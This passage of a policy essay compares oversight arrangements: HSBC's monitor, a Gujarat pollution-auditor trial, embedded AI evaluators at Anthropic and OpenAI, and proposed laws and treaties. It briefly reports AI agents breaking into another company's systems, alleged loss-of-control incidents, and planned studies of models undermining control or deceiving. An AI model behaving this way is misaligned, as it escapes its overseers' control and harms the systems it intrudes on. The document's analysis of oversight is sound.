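The findings did not threaten the companies' listings, because the law punishes obstruction of inspections, not bad auditing. The law has no expiry date, and the PCAOB can issue a new finding if China blocks its inspectors again. At the end of 2022, Congress cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

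### One monitor for American and British regulators

American and British authorities had much less to disagree about over HSBC, a London-based bank with a large American subsidiary. In December 2012 the bank signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. It admitted to failings that had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through the subsidiary, and to handling payments that broke American sanctions. It forfeited $1.256 billion and, according to the department, paid another $665 million in civil penalties. Prosecutors filed criminal charges but put them on hold for five years. They would ask the court to dismiss the case if HSBC kept its promises; otherwise, they could prosecute the bank using its admissions as evidence.

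HSBC also had to hire an independent monitor. The bank proposed three candidates, and the Justice Department could reject them and ask for more. Each had to know both American and British money-laundering law. The job went to Michael Cherkasky, the head of the consultancy Exiger.

Private Banker International reported that Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), HSBC's home supervisor, also required the bank to employ a monitor for its compliance with British rules, and Cherkasky did that job too. The FSA agreed to help the Federal Reserve (2012) supervise a separate American order against the bank. Cherkasky had to send his reports to HSBC's board, the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and the FSA at the same time, according to The Conversation's *Banks on alert as regulators step up pressure on HSBC*. This meant that none of the four could edit a report before the others saw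 it.

Cherkasky repeatedly criticised HSBC. The Independent's *HSBC told to beef up anti-money laundering programme* reports his early finding that many of the bank's reforms "did not begin in earnest until early 2013", which HSBC disputed. He later found that senior managers in an American unit had obstructed an internal review in 2014 and received a more favourable audit report as a result, according to his summary, quoted in the Money Laundering Bulletin's *HSBC monitor cites management resistance amidst progress*. For 2015, he praised the bank for adding 2,584 compliance staff but thought a great deal of work remained, according to Business Recorder's *HSBC comes up short in money laundering vigilance*.

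### Could a court supervise the settlement?

American law normally requires a criminal trial to start within 70 days. A deferred prosecution needs an exemption, which the law allows "with the approval of the court". When prosecutors and HSBC asked for one, Judge John Gleeson of the federal court in Brooklyn decided he could do more than grant it. In July 2013 he approved the whole agreement on condition that he could monitor how the two sides carried it out, and he ordered quarterly reports. In 2015, after receiving a six-page summary of Cherkasky's latest findings, he demanded the full report, which ran to more than 1,000 pages with its appendices.

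That November an HSBC mortgage customer, Hubert Dean Moore, wrote to ask for the report. The bank and the Justice Department opposed him. Gleeson (2016), in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A*, ruled that the public had a right to see most of it. He reasoned that because prosecutors had chosen to file a criminal case in his court, he had to know how it was going, and the public had to be able to judge whether he was doing his job. He added that if the report had shown the bank laundering money on a large scale while the government did nothing, he would have had to act.

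Some of the objections to publication concerned the monitor's obligations to other authorities. Cherkasky had promised foreign regulators confidentiality, and HSBC and the prosecutors warned that publication might lead these regulators to stop his visits or withhold documents. Gleeson accepted this argument and kept five of the six country reports secret. He planned to remove country names and anything the foreign authorities considered confidential from the rest. He also agreed to withhold employees' identities and details that would help criminals. Cherkasky thought a redacted version could be harmless, but warned that removing all the sensitive facts would probably change the report materially.

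In July 2017 the appeal court reversed the order. The ruling, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017), gave three reasons:

- The Constitution leaves decisions about prosecution to the executive, and courts must presume that prosecutors act properly unless there is evidence that they have not. A judge has "no roving commission to monitor prosecutors' out-of-court activities".
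- The court's "approval" covers only whether the agreement is a genuine chance for the defendant to show good conduct, and not a trick to delay a trial.
- The report might matter to a judge later, for example if prosecutors accused HSBC of breaking the agreement. Until then it was not a court document, and the public had no right to see it as one.

The judges still allowed courts to intervene in cases of real misconduct, such as one that a whistleblower reports to the court. This exception is hard to use because a judge needs some sign of wrongdoing before demanding the monitor's report, which is the document most likely to show that prosecutors were ignoring a bank's crimes. Judge Pooler, a member of the panel, agreed with the result but asked Congress to give courts explicit power to supervise such agreements, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks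 Release of HSBC Monitor Report*.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator that had replaced the FSA, could read the reports without anyone's permission. It began investigating HSBC after Cherkasky raised concerns about the bank's progress, as O'Neill (2017) reported in *HSBC Faces UK Probe Into AML Controls*. This is a good argument for dual reporting, because a second authority with its own powers could act on the findings whatever the first one did.

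Neither authority got HSBC to fix everything while the monitor was there. The FCA later fined HSBC's British bank £63.9 million for serious weaknesses in its transaction monitoring between March 2010 and March 2018, a period that includes all five years of the American agreement. The weaknesses might have been worse without Cherkasky, but there is no way to know how HSBC would have done without a monitor.

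### A controlled trial in Gujarat

Researchers working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat had a comparison group. Since 1996 the state's more polluting factories had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

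Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. They left 240 under the old system, as a control group, and changed the rules for the other 233, the treatment group:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
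- Engineering colleges back-checked 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Even at a 20% rate, an auditor with several plants would probably face at least one back-check. If each visit had an independent 20% chance, an auditor who made 15 visits would have more than a 95% chance of at least one.

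Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked control plants, whose auditors did not expect it. For soot and dust from boilers, the control auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, and the back-checks found 59% above it. Most of the false figures were just under the limit, where they looked plausible. The results for all pollutants, rounded, were:

| Readings within the legal limit | Control plants | Treatment plants |
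|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the change.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings at treatment plants were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the drop was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, from 57% to 60%, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many stayed over the limit. These plants had the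 strongest reason to cut because the regulator penalized extreme violations most heavily. It issued a closure warning or had the plant's power cut off in more than 70% of cases where readings were above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they were just over it.

A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the average reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They considered the extreme readings genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

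### Which change did the work?

The trial cannot show which change mattered, because every plant in the treatment group got random assignment of auditors, payment from the pool, a higher fee and back-checks together. There were too few plants to test each change separately. The accuracy bonus was added a year later, and reported pollution at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it started. This suggests the bonus helped, but no comparison group kept the other changes without the bonus, so something else that happened at the same time could explain the rise.

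Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could simply keep the extra money. Back-checks would be less effective if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. This is plausible economic reasoning, but not a result of the experiment. Two years may also have been too short for the auditors and the colleges to start colluding.

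### What one regulator can and cannot settle

The Gujarat trial tested the powers to appoint and pay an auditor, together with back-checks. It did not test who should receive the report or who should be able to withdraw an auditor's licence, because in each group the plant and the regulator both received the report and the regulator could withdraw the licence. The PCAOB and HSBC cases concern some of the powers the trial did not test, such as choosing the files and reading or publishing the results, but neither case had a control group.

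The trial is most useful where the host authority is also the party under audit, such as a ministry building a road with donors' money. It gives good reason to stop that ministry from choosing and paying its own auditor. It is less useful where two authorities want different things. In Gujarat, a truthful auditor had only one regulator to satisfy, and that regulator was willing to punish polluters. A Chinese audit firm that had handed its files to the PCAOB without permission would have satisfied American law and broken Chinese law. Random assignment and a flat fee would not have helped, because the pressure came from a government, not the client.

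With two authorities, someone also has to decide who chooses the pool of auditors, who draws names from it, and whose back-check counts when the two authorities' results differ. If a ministry rewards low readings and a donor council rewards accurate ones, their incentives can cancel out, as the common agency models predict. Testing this would require two real authorities with different aims. The trial could, for example, let either authority dismiss the auditors at some plants and require both to agree to a dismissal at the others.

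## Outside evaluators inside AI companies, 2023 to December 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI systems choose their own outside auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial. These auditors usually call themselves evaluators, and many work for small non-profit research groups. They examine AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, for dangerous abilities like hacking and for misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. In 2026 some became embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for a period with access to its internal systems and staff.

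An embedded evaluator has a host company but little backing from any wider body. No treaty organisation or council of donors supports it, and under the present agreements the company can end the work without the consent of anyone outside. The evaluator's findings go to the company and, after redaction, to the public.

### From short tests to embedded staff

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it launched in 2023. Evaluators typically gave a model tasks, scored the results and estimated what it could do. Governments soon ran tests too, and in November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software, and found that known tricks could still get it to answer requests it should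 have refused, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The companies had agreed to such tests voluntarily.

These tests had limits. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and expected that more work would have drawn better results from the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also thought that testing before release was not enough by itself. Companies use their best models internally before they sell them, so a test at release comes late. It also does not show whether staff follow the company's safety rules.

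METR moved on to checking the companies' own arguments about risk. To review an Anthropic report in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research, and had cited a survey of its staff. A May 2026 review (METR, 2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way and that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". Scoring the model's answers would not have exposed these problems. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

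That summer, from 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI let one researcher from each of two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, into its offices to examine the system that monitors its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and their company-issued devices never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive material. The evaluators could not disclose the removals on their own authority, so readers could not judge how much was missing.

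### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. OpenAI was under particular pressure because its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

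Anthropic agreed to terms with METR on this basis in October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly describe and dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

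Anthropic cannot publish all its evidence about risk because some of it would be useful to criminals or competitors, as the company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). An evaluator can read the evidence and tell the public what it implies.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison is too generous, because METR is at Anthropic by Anthropic's invitation. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank cannot remove the examiner.

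Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only group in the top tier, which has the strongest rights. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is working under these terms as it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

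### Accenture and the letter on commercial ties

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for evaluations, although AI companies have given it free use of their models. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. On 18 September the two companies announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in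 *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings.

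Accenture appears to fail the second of these conditions. The third offers less protection than it seems to. Factories in Gujarat did not need to pay their auditors by result, because an auditor who wanted to keep the client already had a reason to report favourably. Accenture could lose a large contract and its relationship with one of its main software suppliers. This does not show that its evaluators will be dishonest, but readers will have trouble knowing how much weight to give a favourable report.

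Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for paying them. Until such a system exists, the company must either pay an evaluator itself or rely on groups that can raise their own money.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's findings

On 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, METR published two reports on the company after interviewing staff and spending about 11 weeks with internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the difference to help from AI. It also thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development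 amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was presumably unwelcome shortly before a share sale. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and the assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

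Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He added that this review was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it.

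The road-map argument is serious for anyone who worries about the pace of AI, but it also suits the company, which is the one applying it. METR's right to describe the gaps partly addresses this problem, because readers know that the strongest evidence is missing. They still have to take METR's word for what that evidence implies. Checking METR's interpretation would require a second evaluator with access to the same files.

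### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information. It also says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

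Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak says the company said the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and responds that talking to METR was the job.

Outsiders cannot settle this without the investigation's evidence. A company that admits evaluators needs rules about what its staff may pass on, and safety researchers can break such rules like anyone else. But the dismissals affect evaluators whichever account is right. In the road example, the ministry could leave the accountant in her post and fire the clerk who showed her the invoices, and other clerks might then hesitate to help her. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals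 had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, which it calls embedded assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or later models, under control.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A second, broader assessment of monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope.
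- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on the blog thezvi that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

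Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and METR's at Anthropic make a useful comparison.

| Power | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Setting the scope | METR assesses risks, incidents and company practices | Both agree on the claims, models and periods to examine |
| Granting access | Close to that of the company's risk teams | Selected code, data, test results and model versions |
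| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves the employees; Apollo can suggest names |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, with a limit on what employees tell it |
| Redacting | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot.

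### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation on the speaker's word alone. If an engineer says that a team skipped a safety check on an unreleased model, for example, Apollo can ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, in which the company confirms the information. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for independent proof, such as a log of the tests the team ran, and publish if it finds some. If the proof is outside the access it has agreed with OpenAI, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits its conclusions.

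Requesting an attestation is sensible because an employee can be mistaken or know only part of what happened, and a public accusation is hard to take back. But OpenAI also learns from the request that someone has talked, and since it approves the employees Apollo can speak to, it may be able to guess who. An engineer who remembers the October dismissals could reasonably decide to say nothing.

Apollo's terms provide for conversations with OpenAI employees, but OpenAI controls who takes part. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person. METR had asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff.

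### Do OpenAI's terms meet its pledge?

OpenAI's critics have the stronger argument about what Altman promised. No employee is limited to working on agreed questions and talking to approved colleagues. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read Slack, where staff message one another. Mowshowitz observed that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

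OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR, which Boise State Public Radio carried, that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the list.

METR has broad access at one company and access to a single training run at the other, so a lack of expertise cannot explain the gap. Mowshowitz thought the agreements fell well short of the pledge but welcomed them because the assessors were credible and OpenAI had let them in voluntarily. He also had reservations about how much would reach the public. For example, Transluce will be unable to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

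### The White House accord

OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Donald Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with six executives, one each from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

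The accord commits each company to four layers of control. First, the company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes a separate assessment. Finally, a committee of independent directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clauses.

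This resembles the audit of a listed company's accounts, in which an outside auditor reports to a committee of the board, but the accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. None of the accord's layers includes a report to a public authority, whereas HSBC's monitor reported to three of them as well as to the bank's board. Under the accord, an AI company's directors could read an alarming report and do nothing about it.

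The arrangement still has some value because managers have a harder time hiding a report that reaches independent directors, and a director who ignores a written warning runs a legal risk if harm follows. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though the signatories accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would work.

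The accord's vagueness about access may matter as much as its lack of enforcement. OpenAI's four pilots plausibly satisfy the accord, as Mowshowitz concedes, even though they give the assessors far less access than an employee has.

### What law adds, and what bills would add

The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to determine whether a company complies with the law, if the company's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts for these evaluations. They report to the Commission, and the company cannot dismiss them. The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever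 is higher.

The European power is narrower than embedded evaluation because it lets the Commission examine a model but not keep people in a company's offices to watch how it makes decisions. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover some of the models that METR and Apollo are studying. A voluntary EU code of practice from 2025 partly fills the gap. Companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their riskier models, with some exceptions, but they choose the evaluators themselves.

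California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act takes a lighter approach, requiring large developers to disclose how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, but they do not have to hire an auditor. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly independent audit, with a redacted copy for the public and the full report available to the attorney general. The state can also seek evidence through lawsuits. In November 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI over what he described as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

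*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further, none of which was law in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so an unfavourable evaluation could immediately hold up the release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

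| Rule or proposal | Status | Who receives the findings | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | A committee of the company's board | The company |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission | The Commission, for experts it appoints |
| California's 2025 act | In force | The company, which discloses outsiders' role to the public | The company |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Bills | The new regulator | The regulator, if it employs the evaluators |
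| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The new regulator | The government |

The condition in the fourth row is important because developers who hired their own evaluators could drop one who was too strict, even if a regulator relied on those evaluators and received their findings.

Government evaluators would be the first in this field whom an AI company could not remove. But governments have an interest in AI for their armed forces and intelligence services, and American intelligence agencies used UNSCOM's inspections, so a company would have reason to worry about who else would read its secrets. Government evaluators would also miss things they should see if the agency could not pay enough to recruit people who understand the models. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in a field where METR measured a doubling of speed within a year.

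### Licensed private verifiers

Some proposals try to keep private expertise and add a public authority above it. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest that governments should decide what outcomes they want, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Licensed firms could pay competitive salaries and change their tests faster than a legislature can change a law. They would compete to find better methods, and the government would only have to check whether each firm was achieving the required results. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer.)

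California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, originally proposed a voluntary version of this approach. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm.

The main objection is that developers would choose their own verifiers. A verifier that fails too many models would lose customers to one that passes them, and the legal protection makes an easy pass worth more. Supporters can answer that the government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but this second-tier oversight works only if the government can tell when a verifier has been lenient. Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator could also withdraw auditors' licences, and false reports were still common.

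A licensing authority could borrow the Gujarat trial's random assignment, pooled pay and back-checks, but they would be harder to carry out in AI evaluation. Ahmedabad and Surat had enough auditors to make random assignment meaningful, whereas only a few groups can currently do a deep evaluation of a leading AI model. With so few groups, a regulator might also hesitate to withdraw a licence, because the country would lose much of its capacity to evaluate these models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

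A licensing authority would also have to specify how thorough an audit must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. The first covers time-limited audits of particular systems. The fourth involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for advanced AI developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It calls for more technical work before anyone could apply the highest levels.

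The levels would make it harder to use the word "audited" for both Transluce's six weeks and METR's much broader access. Current practice is still far from the top level. Evaluators at both OpenAI and Anthropic depend largely on the company for the records they examine, so a company that wanted to mislead them could try to keep the relevant files elsewhere. The top level would require a way to detect that.

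## Proposals for AI inspectors under national and international authorities

No treaty gives inspectors the right to enter an AI company. Accascina notes in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026) that the United Nations has produced reports and ethical guidelines on AI and set up a scientific panel, but that no international body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Britain and the United States get assurance from their own institutes, which test leading models, and Accascina asks why the other 191 states should not have the same.

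The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk about AI. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks (2026), a national security site, notes that these measures include no verification or enforcement, and compares them to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Trump did not want to go further while America was ahead, saying "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

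Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel can work, each government must make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. In November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump also favoured minimal safety measures, but when reporters asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem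 Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*), which inspectors would need before they could check compliance.

### National oversight first

One proposal is to start with national regulators. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend that governments give near-term priority to overseeing the laboratories directly while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. A national regulator can compel a company to hand over documents and punish it for lying. An international team would also need somebody competent to work with in each country.

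China does not yet have an obvious candidate for an AI inspection authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists ministries, security services and the army among the bodies with a stake in AI, but finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. It predicts that a mixture of technical and political channels, rather than a single treaty, will emerge over at least a year or two. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, because companies and universities have much of the knowledge while governments have the power to act. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

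Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. But the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that current rules do not give outside evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. The evaluators embedded in American companies have no legal right to such a role either, since they depend on the companies' consent.

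China may also make national oversight a condition for serious talks. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes a post by an account linked to Chinese state media, which said substantive discussions could begin only after the United States shows that its safety rules are equally effective for its own companies.

The weakness of this approach is that each country would have to believe the other's regulator. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. It does cite civil nuclear power as a useful precedent, since IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries. In turn, a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether an American regulator would report a violation that the White House wanted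 to hide. According to Accascina, the White House took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone and, two weeks later, let about a hundred American institutions use it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not cover how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set standards for civilian AI and certify the countries whose regulatory oversight met them, but not companies or individual AI projects. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* says the model comes from existing international bodies such as those for aviation and shipping.

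This is second-tier oversight, so a company would deal mainly with its own government. Countries could enforce the standards by refusing imports that relied on AI from an uncertified country. For example, a government might refuse a medical scanner if its manufacturer had used AI from such a country to design it. America similarly put pressure on China's government by threatening to delist Chinese companies.

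A ban like this would be hard to apply because a finished scanner may show no sign of which model helped design it. It would also work much better against a small country than against the United States or China, since few governments could afford to refuse a large share of American or Chinese goods. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate while its army trained a dangerous model.

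### A treaty body with its own inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in these facilities.

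An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take four years to reach the 10²⁴ operations at which runs are banned, but only about 15 days to reach the monitoring threshold. The 16-chip limit would therefore do a lot to prevent banned runs on unmonitored hardware, but very little to prevent smaller runs that require approval.

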